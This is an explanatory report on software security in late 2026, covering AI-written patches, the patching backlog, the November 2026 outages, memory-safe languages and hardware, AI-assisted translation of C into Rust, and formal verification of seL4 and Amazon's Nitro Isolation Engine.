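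The first large public trial of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. A patch had to fix the flaw without breaking the program. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task. In the six months to October 2025, Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Researchers reviewed each fix before it was submitted.

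Those results show that AI could write acceptable patches cheaply more than a year ago. How many bad patches slip through depends heavily on the tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined AI-written repairs that a popular programming benchmark had accepted. Of these, 7.8 percent failed the developers' full test suite. Nearly 30 percent behaved differently from the human repair, and on inspection more than a quarter of those were certainly wrong. The tools dated from 2025 and the bugs were mostly ordinary, so the rates for current models on security flaws may well be lower. But a better model does not improve the tests, and attackers look for what a faulty security patch missed. PHP's incomplete October repair left such an opening.

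According to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview by June to write patches as well as find flaws. Drafting a patch this way takes little effort, so the backlog shifts to reviewers, who have to decide whether a plausible change is correct. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

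### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has a different problem, the volume of patches, because most of its vulnerabilities are already fixed when they are published. Since 2024 the kernel's developers have issued their own CVE numbers. They give one to almost any bug that might affect security, normally only after fixing it. The kernel CVEs that Google counted between January and August averaged about 20 a day, and each is a patch for system owners to consider.

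Nobody can assess 20 kernel patches a day one at a time, so most system owners are better off regularly installing the whole updated kernel. This is harder for companies that maintain their own modified version, because they have to port each patch to older code, where it may not apply, and test it again.

The Linux kernel's rules let developers use AI to write a change, but a named person has to sign off on it and take responsibility for it. Every AI-written fix therefore takes up a maintainer's time. If AI makes contributors ten times as productive but doesn't speed up reviewers, review becomes the slowest stage.

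### Installing a patch on a running service

Installing a patch changes a working system, and sometimes the change breaks it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 went to customers' machines all at once. Operators normally use a staged rollout instead, which means installing the patch on a small group of machines, watching them, and then widening the group. If a defect shows itself on any one machine with probability *r* while the operator is watching, a first group of *n* machines reveals it with probability

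1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a defect affects one machine in a thousand, a group of 100 machines has a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and a group of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. A large cloud company has enough machines for the larger group, but a firm with 50 servers has to rely on others installing the patch first. If the defect appears only under conditions that don't occur during the watching period, the failure rate *r* is zero for that period and a group of any size will miss it.

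When a patch causes problems, operators go back to the previous version, which is called rollback. This works well for a new feature, but rolling back a security patch reopens the vulnerability after attackers have had the chance to study the patch.

Many patches also need a restart, because a program already in memory keeps running the old code. Services that run on many servers restart a few at a time while the others carry the traffic. The Linux kernel also supports live patching, which replaces individual functions while the machine runs, but it suits small changes, not deep ones. Most organisations have a machine that other systems depend on and nobody has restarted for years, and its owners may not know whether it will start again.

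These risks grow with the number of repairs. Reuters' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), citing the security company Qualys, reports that Microsoft repaired more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, implying about 60 then. Suppose one repair in a thousand breaks something important, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breakage is then about 6 percent with 60 repairs and 70 percent with 1,200. Microsoft ships its repairs in bundles, so they are not really independent, but more repairs still make a breakage more likely.

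Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that emergency patches now reach core infrastructure within hours, often without a full test cycle. These patches also change the parts that everything else depends on, such as kernels and network components.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, lists outages that hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic, the business-software company Workday, Chase bank, United Airlines, the National Security Agency and Apple's online services within six days. Every operator denied a hack, and many people blamed hurried patches instead. The evidence that patches were the cause is good in one case, mixed for the banks, and poor for the two largest outages.

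Patching disrupted the NSA's internal network for classified messages for three days from 17 November. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that patching after a PHP vulnerability had caused some systems "to not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). An anonymous source confirmed this to Matishak and added that managers were staggering employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

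The source for that second account could not say whether AI had found the flaw. FTRCRP's *Patchmageddon, a Flooded Sky, and a Warning from PST* (2026), a small security digest, reports that CBS News tied the outage to PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws that researchers had reported in August with AI's help. If CBS is right, the NSA was still installing those patches almost four weeks after it joined the FBI and CISA in telling everyone else to patch at once or go offline.

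Accounts of the bank failures conflict. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were behind the "banking outages", in a week when Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had trouble. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same, and Tangermann (2026) repeated the story under the confident headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from a little-known fact-checking site, points out that the *Sun* had three anonymous sources and that official explanations contradicted them.

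Since then, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has said on the record that real-time security patching caused recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). FTRCRP reports that Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises and called the fault "not cyber-related", which leaves open how the bug got there.

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a fix, but does not describe it as a security fix. In July the company began installing the fix, a change to Windows, on the servers that direct traffic to its online services. The rollout was staged over several weeks and reached every region, and the fix ran for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that could freeze a server under certain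 heavy loads. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines.

An automatic switch then moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, onto the same servers, nearly 14 percent of which were already out of service because of an unrelated problem. As servers froze, the traffic system sent their users to healthy ones, which froze in turn. The failure spread worldwide in under two hours, and at the worst point more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Another fault stopped partitions from containing the failure as they should have.

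Rollback helped little because the change was months old and the usual tools could not undo it quickly. Servers that came back received all the waiting traffic at once and froze again, so engineers had to take them out of service in groups, repair and restart them, and let users back gradually. The NSA's managers took much the same approach with people. In both cases the operators could not turn everything back on at once, and a plan for emergency patching needs to allow for this.

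A faulty upgrade, not a patch, caused the air traffic failure of 13 November, which stopped departures across the United States for four and three-quarter hours and made 17 of the 22 centres that control planes between airports unstable. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the contractor L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router, a problem made worse when it moved a circuit from copper to optical fibre. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that a new router on a flawed fibre line had caused the failure, as AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports.

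Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the outages were separate and linked to "maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). That phrase covers patches, upgrades and much else, so it doesn't establish that security patches were responsible. At the same hearing, the FBI's deputy director said the bureau had no sign of malicious activity behind any of the failures. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Operators could then avoid changing several connected systems on the same day. But the more people who know about a patch in advance, the more likely it is to leak, and a leak forced PHP to release a day early.

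### Which patches to install first

The experts Forlini interviewed disagree about what the failures mean. Shah calls them "a failure of implementation", and Jeff Collins of the technology company WanAware says that discovery now runs at machine speed while testing still runs at human speed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks some disruption is a necessary part of repair, like closing a cracked bridge, and hopes the flood will peak and then subside. That would require people to fix flaws faster than they write new ones, and nobody has shown that they can.

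Steinhauer's bridge can be put as an inequality. Waiting another day to test a patch makes sense when

Δ*q* × *D* > Δ*e* × *B*,

where Δ*q* is how much the day of testing lowers the chance of an outage, *D* is what the outage would cost, Δ*e* is how much the delay raises the chance of a break-in, and *B* is what the break-in would cost. For most patches Δ*e* is tiny. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 CVEs published in 2026 by mid-November, as Reuters reports, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4 percent. For a flaw that attackers are already using on a machine facing the internet, Δ*e* can be large within hours. An organisation that rushes every patch therefore takes on a lot of outage risk for little protection, and one that tests every patch for a month leaves itself open where it matters.

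It is hard to know which patches are urgent, and severity scores are a poor guide. Microsoft's November release fixed between 1,093 and 1,259 vulnerabilities, depending on who counts. In *IT Pros Weekly Roundup*, Trent (2026) considers the most important to be a flaw in the mail program Outlook that could leak a user's login data. It was rated only "Moderate", so an owner who installed patches in order of severity would have reached it late, even though attackers were already exploiting it.

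CISA's directive BOD 26-04, which is binding on US federal agencies, ranks patches by risk. Exploitation is the clearest sign of risk, and CISA added the Outlook flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue the day the patch came out. Deadlines differ even among exploited flaws. According to FTRCRP, seven of the 13 flaws that CISA added between 10 and 18 November had a three-day deadline.

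Three days is also the average time Rapid7 found between disclosure and exploitation, so an agency that takes the full three days may still patch too late. That deadline allows little more than a short staged rollout, but the tests an agency gives up may not have caught the worst problems anyway, since Microsoft's defect went unnoticed through several weeks of staged rollout and more than three months of worldwide use. When patches are ranked by known exploitation, somebody has to be attacked before a flaw gets priority. Owners can partly make up for this by also ranking on whether outsiders can reach the machine and what they would gain from it. To do that they have to know what runs where, and in October many owners of machines running PHP found that they didn't know.

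### Machines that can seldom stop

Ranking helps only if operators can install the patch. The controller that runs a hospital's ventilation may be 20 years old, and stopping it means closing the operating theatres. Power stations, water works and factories often install changes only during planned shutdowns, which may be a year or more apart. The equipment's maker usually has to approve the patch first, because a software change could alter a valve's timing or void a safety certificate.

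If a plant stops every *T* years, a patch that comes out at a random moment waits *T*/2 years on average. If λ serious flaws a year come to light in the plant's software, then on average

λ × *T* / 2

of them have a patch that nobody has installed. With four flaws a year and a shutdown every two years, that is four open flaws on average and eight just before each shutdown. Faster patch writing hardly matters here. Cutting the work from 14 days to one reduces the average time from report to repair from 379 days to 366. Faster discovery does matter, because doubling λ doubles the number of open flaws, and attackers can read the patches for all of them.

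The usual way to patch without a shutdown is to add a spare. A plant with two controllers can patch one while the other runs, and large power and telecommunications operators often build their systems this way. This requires roughly twice as much equipment, and the two controllers must be able to work together while running different software versions. The FAA's routers could not work together, even though they were all meant to be in service.

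A patch has to go through more steps to reach embedded devices, such as meters, cameras and medical pumps. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, which would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Anthropic reports that the maintainers have patched it, so it counts as finished on the Glasswing dashboard. But each device's maker also has to put the new library into its firmware (the software built into the device), test it on each model and offer it to customers, who then have to install it. Some devices have no way to receive an update, and some makers no longer exist. Nobody has a count of how many devices now run the repaired version.

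Replacing the old equipment is slow and has its own risks. Geller (2026), in *What the hell is going on?*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems designed without today's threats in mind. L3Harris had to move the FAA's network from copper to fibre while planes were flying, and had finished more than 70 percent of the move when the routers failed.

Owners who cannot patch can sometimes disable the flawed function. According to FTRCRP, the FAA switched off the broadcasting feature on all the new routers after the ground stop, while L3Harris asked the manufacturer for a permanent software change. Switching off a feature takes minutes and is easy to reverse, but it works only when the machine can do its job without that feature. Otherwise, the owner has to rely on barriers that keep attackers from reaching the flaw.

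## Removing whole classes of vulnerability with memory safety

A patch repairs one flaw, and only after somebody has found it. If the language or the processor makes a kind of flaw impossible, nobody has to find, report or patch individual cases, and attackers won't find one however long they search. Memory errors are the obvious kind to start with. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a talk by a DARPA programme manager (Wallach, 2026), attributes roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors in C or C++. The Linux kernel is also written mostly in C.

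### A write past the end of a buffer

In an example from Wallach, a C program sets aside eight bytes (a buffer) for a password and keeps a number called `success`, which starts at 0. It copies the user's input into the buffer without checking the length, the same mistake as in the hospital's booking program. It sets `success` to 1 if the password is right, and prints a welcome if `success` is anything but 0. If `success` comes right after the buffer in memory, someone who types 20 letters fills the buffer, overwrites `success`, and gets the welcome without knowing the password. Even typing the right password writes one byte too far, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text. In serious attacks, the overwritten value may decide which code runs next.

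Rust, a language that offers the same low-level control as C, prevents this with bounds checks. Arrays know their length, and a program that tries to write to the ninth place of an eight-place array stops. A second common error is to go on using memory after releasing it, when it may already hold something else. Rust rules this out through ownership. Each value has one owner, the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of use, and no reference to the value may last longer than that. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks this in advance:

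```
let view;
{
    let name = String::from("Ada");
    view = &name;
}                        // the memory for `name` is released here
println!("{}", view);    // so the compiler rejects the program
```

The equivalent C program would compile and print whatever happened to be in that memory.

Some code has to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Rust allows this in blocks marked `unsafe`, and one mistake there can undo memory safety for the whole program. A failed check still stops the program, which can cause an outage. Wallach traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to Rust code that stopped when a value was missing. An outage is usually better for the owner than an intruder running code on the server.

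### Android's record

The best evidence on changing languages comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where Google concentrated on writing new code in memory-safe languages rather than rewriting old code. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent in six years, according to Google (2024). Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink merely because people found more flaws of other kinds. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20 percent in 2025.

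Writing new code in memory-safe languages can work without rewriting the old code. People find and fix flaws in old code over time, so the total falls if new code adds few. But this approach relies on the remaining flaws being hard to find. Mythos Preview found very old flaws in other projects, so Android's remaining C and C++ code may be less safe than its record suggests.

Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++. A rate based on one case is uncertain. If such finds are random events, seeing only one would still be compatible with an expected number as high as five or six, or about 1.1 per million lines. That is still some 900 times fewer than in C and C++. People have also had longer to search the older code, so the gap may narrow, but it is unlikely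 to narrow by a factor of 900.

The single case was an overflow in `unsafe` code in an image decoder. Google caught it before release, and Android's memory allocator (the software that allocates memory to programs) would have turned the overflow into a crash anyway. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is `unsafe` (about 200,000 lines). At the rate found in C and C++ code, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities.

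Rust changes at Google also spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, though teams may have chosen Rust for easier jobs. If Rust does shorten review, it helps reviewers handle the AI-written patches now piling up.

### Checks in the processor

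Much of the world's C and C++ code will stay in use for decades. Hardware can protect it without a rewrite by checking each memory access as the program runs.

Memory tagging assigns a small number, called a tag, to each block of memory a program requests and stores the same tag in the pointer the program uses to find that block. The processor compares the two tags at every access and stops the program if they differ. Tags are four bits long, so they have 16 possible values.

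Tagging always stops a write that runs past the end of one allocation into the next, because the allocator gives neighbouring allocations different tags. But if an attacker can redirect a pointer elsewhere, a random tag matches by luck one time in 16, and *n* independent accesses of this kind all succeed with probability (1/16)^*n*, or one in 256 for two accesses. That is strong protection against an attacker with one attempt, but much weaker against one who can try thousands of machines. Roughly the same odds apply to an old pointer into memory that the program has since released and reused several times.

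An attacker who learns the tags does not have to guess them. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how researchers got past tagging on Google's Pixel phones by measuring tiny differences in the processor's timing. Apple designed its own chips so that tags do not affect that timing. The chips also check each access immediately, because a delay would give an attacker time to act. Every iPhone 17 protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes this way. Apple admits that tagging does not catch an overflow inside a single allocation. If the password buffer and `success` were in the same allocation, they would share a tag and the attack would still work.

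SRI International and the University of Cambridge developed CHERI, which replaces pointers with capabilities. On Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, a capability consists of 64 bits of address, 64 bits that mainly record the limits of the memory it may access, and one extra bit that marks it as valid. The processor checks the limits at every access. A program can narrow the limits, but any attempt to widen them or tamper with the capability clears the valid bit and makes the capability unusable. The protection does not rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or steal, and an access outside the limits always fails if the software set them correctly.

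Released memory is harder to protect, because an old capability that points to it still has correct limits. The system has to hold the memory back from reuse until it has found and cancelled the old capabilities, a process called revocation. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that CheriBSD, the main operating system for CHERI, does not yet do this in its kernel, where the searches might slow the machine too much. CHERI's guarantees also assume that the chip works as designed. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) shows in an emulator that flipping bits in the hardware can defeat them, though an attacker would need a way to cause such faults.

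### What CHERI would have stopped

Several groups have reviewed past vulnerabilities to see which ones CHERI would have stopped. Microsoft (2020) examined the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019. A company led partly by CHERI's developers examined five years of flaws in desktop software, with results in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021). UKRI (2025), a British public research funder that has supported CHERI, reviewed studies of several software packages. Li and colleagues examined 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels.

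| Study | Flaws examined | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Memory-safety flaws only | At least two thirds, with other protections |
| UKRI | Memory-safety flaws only | 70% to 100%, depending on the package |
| Light Blue Touchpaper | All kinds, desktop software | 73.8% |
| Li and colleagues | All kinds, two kernels | 61% with revocation, 35% without |

The kernel figures are lower partly because kernels have many flaws that are not memory errors, such as two parts of the system waiting for each other forever. Only the 35 percent figure describes CheriBSD's current kernel. Li and colleagues estimate that CHERI with revocation would stop 70 percent of a smaller set of flaws in Linux device drivers, and Rust 84 percent. All these studies examined past flaws found on ordinary hardware. Attackers facing CHERI would look harder for the kinds of flaws it misses.

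CHERI's advantage over Rust is that it takes little work to adopt. The desktop team had to change only about 1,600 of 6 million lines (0.026 percent), which took three staff-months. The evidence for CHERI is good, but almost nobody has a machine that uses it. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) describes how 15 teams spent a year evaluating CHERI on Arm's demonstration board. A first chip for small embedded devices came back from the factory only this year, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), which was written by a co-founder of the company that makes the chip.

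### The macOS exploit of May 2026

Many people already use devices with memory tagging. In spring 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif got past Apple's version of it on a Mac with the M5 chip. They found the flaws on 25 April and by 1 May had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Mythos Preview helped them find the flaws quickly, because the flaws were of familiar kinds, and helped throughout the work on the exploit. Bypassing such a new protection was harder for the model to do alone, and Calif credits human experts with that part.

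After Apple fixed the two flaws in macOS 26.6, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* described them. One made the kernel treat one type of object as another. The other made it return memory it had never initialized, exposing any old data left there. Neither starts with an overflow or the use of freed memory, the two errors that tagging mainly catches. CHERI would not have stopped the data leak either, since Li and colleagues list such leaks among the things it misses. Safe Rust prevents both flaws because a program cannot read memory before initializing it or treat one type of object as another.

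Tagging leaves the flaw in the code but makes it harder to exploit. In the attacker's inequality, it raises *c* and lowers *p*, while AI does the opposite. Apple's attack team worked against the design from 2020 to 2025 and could not rebuild any of the real exploit chains it tried, even after substituting new flaws. Calif got past the protection in less than a week, using two flaws that Apple's team had presumably not seen. Easier searching gives attackers more flaws to choose from, and they need only the few that can still be exploited despite tagging.

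This single success does not show how often Apple's protection fails. Experts achieved it with what Calif considers an especially powerful pair of flaws, and the attacker already had to be running a program on the Mac. Apple promised only to make attacks much more expensive, and its protection may still do that.

### Converting old code

Removing memory errors from old C code means rewriting it, which has been too expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that began in June 2025 with six teams, aims to translate C into Rust automatically. DARPA wants the translated code to be as good as a skilled Rust programmer's work.

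Intel's tool for the programme splits a C program into small pieces and has a language model translate them, starting with those the others depend on. It rejects any translation that contains `unsafe` code or does not compile. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, tested it on 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the translations passed all their tests, and with GPT-5.4, 70 did.

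They also translated a command-line program built on libgit2, a widely used library for tracking changes to code, without using its tests. Translating the 112,000 lines cost about $2,500 in model fees, or about two cents a line. The result compiled with no `unsafe` code, but several of its commands crashed immediately, because a compiler can confirm that a program is memory-safe without confirming that it works. It then took eight hours of developers' time and another $6.50 in fees to get the benchmark running and one of the crashing commands producing exactly the right output.

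Wallach thinks producing a translation is easier than showing that it behaves like the original, because old programs often lack good tests. AI can write tests too. Intel had Mythos Preview write them for 68 C libraries, and they exercised a median of 91 percent of the branches (the points where a program can go one way or another) at a median cost of about $4 per library. But tests derived from the old code can only check that the new code behaves the same way, including any mistakes.

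A much larger conversion took place in May 2026. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, consisted largely of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, had Claude port that code to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At least two of them reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, under instructions to assume that the change was wrong. The model fees came to about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year. Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks, all passed before Sumner accepted the new code.

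The port still introduced 19 known defects, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One mistake made an old error reachable, a write one place past the end of a list that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Bun's Zig versions for Mac and Linux ran without bounds checks and would have made that write, whereas the Rust version stopped.

About 4 percent of Bun's Rust is `unsafe`, the same share as Android's, but much of it imitates the old Zig code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated shortly after the port, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks, of which about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. The audit also flagged functions that were declared safe but could still corrupt memory. Around a fifth of Bun is C++ that the port did not change, and Bun still relies on a large C++ engine to run JavaScript.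 Bun now has fewer places where a memory error can occur, but it is not memory-safe as a whole.

At these prices, the model fees for a billion lines would be roughly $23 million to $310 million, a tiny fraction of the trillion dollars. Most of the remaining cost is paying people to check and maintain the result. Bun had tests that did not depend on the old language, and a creator who knew the code and could decide to replace it. Few old C programs have both. Owners also have to install a converted program as an update, so conversion does nothing for the embedded devices that cannot receive updates.

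### What memory safety leaves untouched

CHERIoT (2026), a project that adapts CHERI for small devices, checked its design against the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2025, as listed by MITRE, which runs the CVE register. Recompiling a program for CHERIoT hardware stops six with certainty, and the way CHERIoT structures software addresses five more. Eight, including the top three, mainly affect websites and other software that small devices seldom run. CHERIoT does not stop the remaining six, four of which are access control failures.

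The second and third entries on MITRE's list include injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a command, such as a database query, and the database executes part of that text as an instruction. This involves no memory error, and a website written in Rust can have the flaw as easily as one written in PHP. Missing permission checks don't involve memory errors either. Li and colleagues describe a Linux storage driver that let any user end other users' sessions because it didn't check for administrator rights. The missing authentication and published credentials that AI attack frameworks used this autumn also have nothing to do with memory.

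Light Blue Touchpaper gives the example of a mail program that sends a message unencrypted although the user asked for encryption. Every memory access in the program may be correct. To detect the error, a tool would need a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, and neither a Rust compiler nor a CHERI processor has one.

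## What a formal proof guarantees about running software

Formal verification starts from such a statement, called the specification, and a computer checks every step of the proof that the program meets it. Suppose the hospital's records program uses this C function to decide whether a request to read `length` bytes, beginning at position `start`, stays inside a file of `size` bytes:

```
bool may_read(uint64_t start, uint64_t length, uint64_t size) {
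    return start + length <= size;
}
```

The specification requires the function to return true exactly when *start* + *length* ≤ *size*. The code looks the same, but it uses 64-bit numbers, which stop at 2^64 − 1, so a larger sum starts again from 0. If someone requests 2^64 − 50 bytes starting at position 100, the computed sum is 50, and the function wrongly approves the request for any file of at least 50 bytes.

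### Testing, fuzzing, type checking and proof

Testing means running the function on inputs that somebody picked, and few people would pick that one. Fuzzing tries random inputs, but for a million-byte file, only about one random pair of numbers in 18 trillion triggers the error. Good fuzzers also try extreme values on purpose and would probably catch this case, but they have more trouble when a failure needs an unusual combination of ordinary values. A type checker covers every possible run, but only for fixed kinds of mistake. It confirms that the function takes three 64-bit numbers and returns true or false, so it accepts the function despite the error.

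Formal verification turns the specification into a proof obligation, a mathematical statement that must be true if the program is right. Here the obligation is that, for all values of the three inputs from 0 to 2^64 − 1,

(*start* + *length*) mod 2^64 ≤ *size* if and only if *start* + *length* ≤ *size*.

The left side is what the code computes, and the right side is the specification. The absurd request makes the left side true and the right side false, so no proof exists, and any attempt to write one fails at the wraparound.

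A repaired version checks that `length <= size` and then that `start <= size - length`. It can be proved correct for all 2^192 possible inputs, without running the function, in a short proof. If `length` is greater than `size`, the function returns false, which is right because the request cannot fit. Otherwise, `size - length` cannot drop below zero, so the subtraction doesn't wrap, and the second check is the specification with `length` moved to the other side of the inequality.

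Another option is to keep the old code and add a precondition, a condition that every caller must meet. Here, *start* + *length* must stay below 2^64. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* uses a similar sum to explain the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition under which a step cannot go wrong. The old function is correct when callers meet its precondition, but if a caller outside the proof passes on an attacker's numbers without checking them, the attack still works even though the proof is valid.

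### Refinement

Real systems are too large to prove in one step, so people work in layers. The top layer, the abstract specification, describes what the system does but not how, for instance that a request for memory returns some free block. A detailed model below it settles how the system picks the block. Then comes the C or Rust code, and sometimes the compiled binary that the processor runs. Each layer has to refine the one above, meaning that it never does anything the layer above does not allow. If *B* stands for the set of everything a layer can do,

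*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(code) ⊆ *B*(model) ⊆ *B*(specification).

Any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification then also holds for the binary. People can therefore reason about the short specification, rather than the machine code, to prove that no program can write to another's memory.

Code can meet its specification and still leak secrets. For example, if a specification allows a function to return any number, the code could return one copied from another customer's memory. To prove confidentiality, people compare pairs of runs that differ only in the secret and show that an observer cannot tell them apart.

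### The seL4 kernel

The Linux kernel has full control of the hardware and tens of millions of lines of code, including device drivers, file systems and much else. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines that leaves nearly everything to ordinary programs and mainly isolates those programs from one another. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), written by one of the kernel's creators, lists its uses, which include drones, national security systems and, since 2024, electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO.

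The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the main results. Functional correctness means that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn its contents without permission. The team proved functional correctness first, in 2009. What else has been proved depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and news from Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs.

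| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |

Each row describes a particular configuration running on one processor core. For example, turning on virtual machine support on 32-bit Arm leaves only the proof of functional correctness. The Intel row has the weakest guarantees, and a large share of data-centre servers use that type of processor. The last column matters because compilers sometimes mistranslate code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for one system call that GCC 14.2, a standard C compiler, had mistranslated on RISC-V.

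The proofs also rest on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the management of the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) must be correct, and the hardware must work as its manual describes. Devices such as network cards often write to memory without going through the processor, so the guarantee holds only if the drivers that control them are also verified.

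The foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code. The foundation is reporting on its own product, but the code and proofs are public, and it publishes the product's critical flaws.

In March 2026 Heiser wrote that the verified kernel cannot crash. In July the foundation fixed a crash that affected every earlier version, including verified ones on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough permissions could trigger it by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use, which the kernel did not check for. The proof did not rule this out because it assumes that cache maintenance works correctly. The same release fixed a flaw that let one program overwrite a processor register for another. That flaw also affected verified configurations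 and involved something the proof assumes. The worst flaw, which let an attacker run code with the kernel's full rights, affected only an unverified Intel configuration. The proofs remained valid, but owners of a verified kernel still had to install a critical patch.

For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and also repaired unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. People have therefore already used modern AI to search seL4 for flaws, and according to the foundation, the proofs did not cover the flaws it helped to fix.

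The striking contrast between seL4 and Linux is misleading because Linux is so much larger. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single $1.2 million run in which an AI system found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain full control. The kernel has some 40 million lines, so that is about one such flaw per 42,000 lines. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would most likely have none even without a proof. By Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, it would have 10 to 30 bugs of any kind. The fairest comparison is with seL4's own unverified code, which did turn out to have defects, because it comes from the same project.

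### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used the Nitro Hypervisor since 2017 to isolate customers' virtual machines from one another. The hypervisor also contains business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features, and its engineers had not designed it to be formally verified. So they moved the code that enforces isolation into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and the rest of the hypervisor can no longer access customers' data.

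The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created, what resources they get and when they run. For any step that touches a customer's memory or processor state, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before carrying it out. John Rushby described this arrangement in 1981 and called the small component a separation kernel. The arrangement helps with a proof because a mistake in the large, unverified part can misallocate resources but cannot expose a customer's memory, as long as the engine rejects improper requests.

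The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust, leaving out features that are hard to reason about. The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 when *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the work. For the operations they cover, the proofs show that the engine meets its specification, always finishes, stays memory-safe and never stops on a runtime error.

In an example from Amazon Science, a virtual processor sends the engine a request to switch it on. Only a running processor can send a request, so this one is a mistake, and the specification requires the engine to return an "already on" error and leave everything else unchanged. An ordinary test would check for the error but would rarely check that the rest of the server's state had stayed the same, which is the part that matters for isolation.

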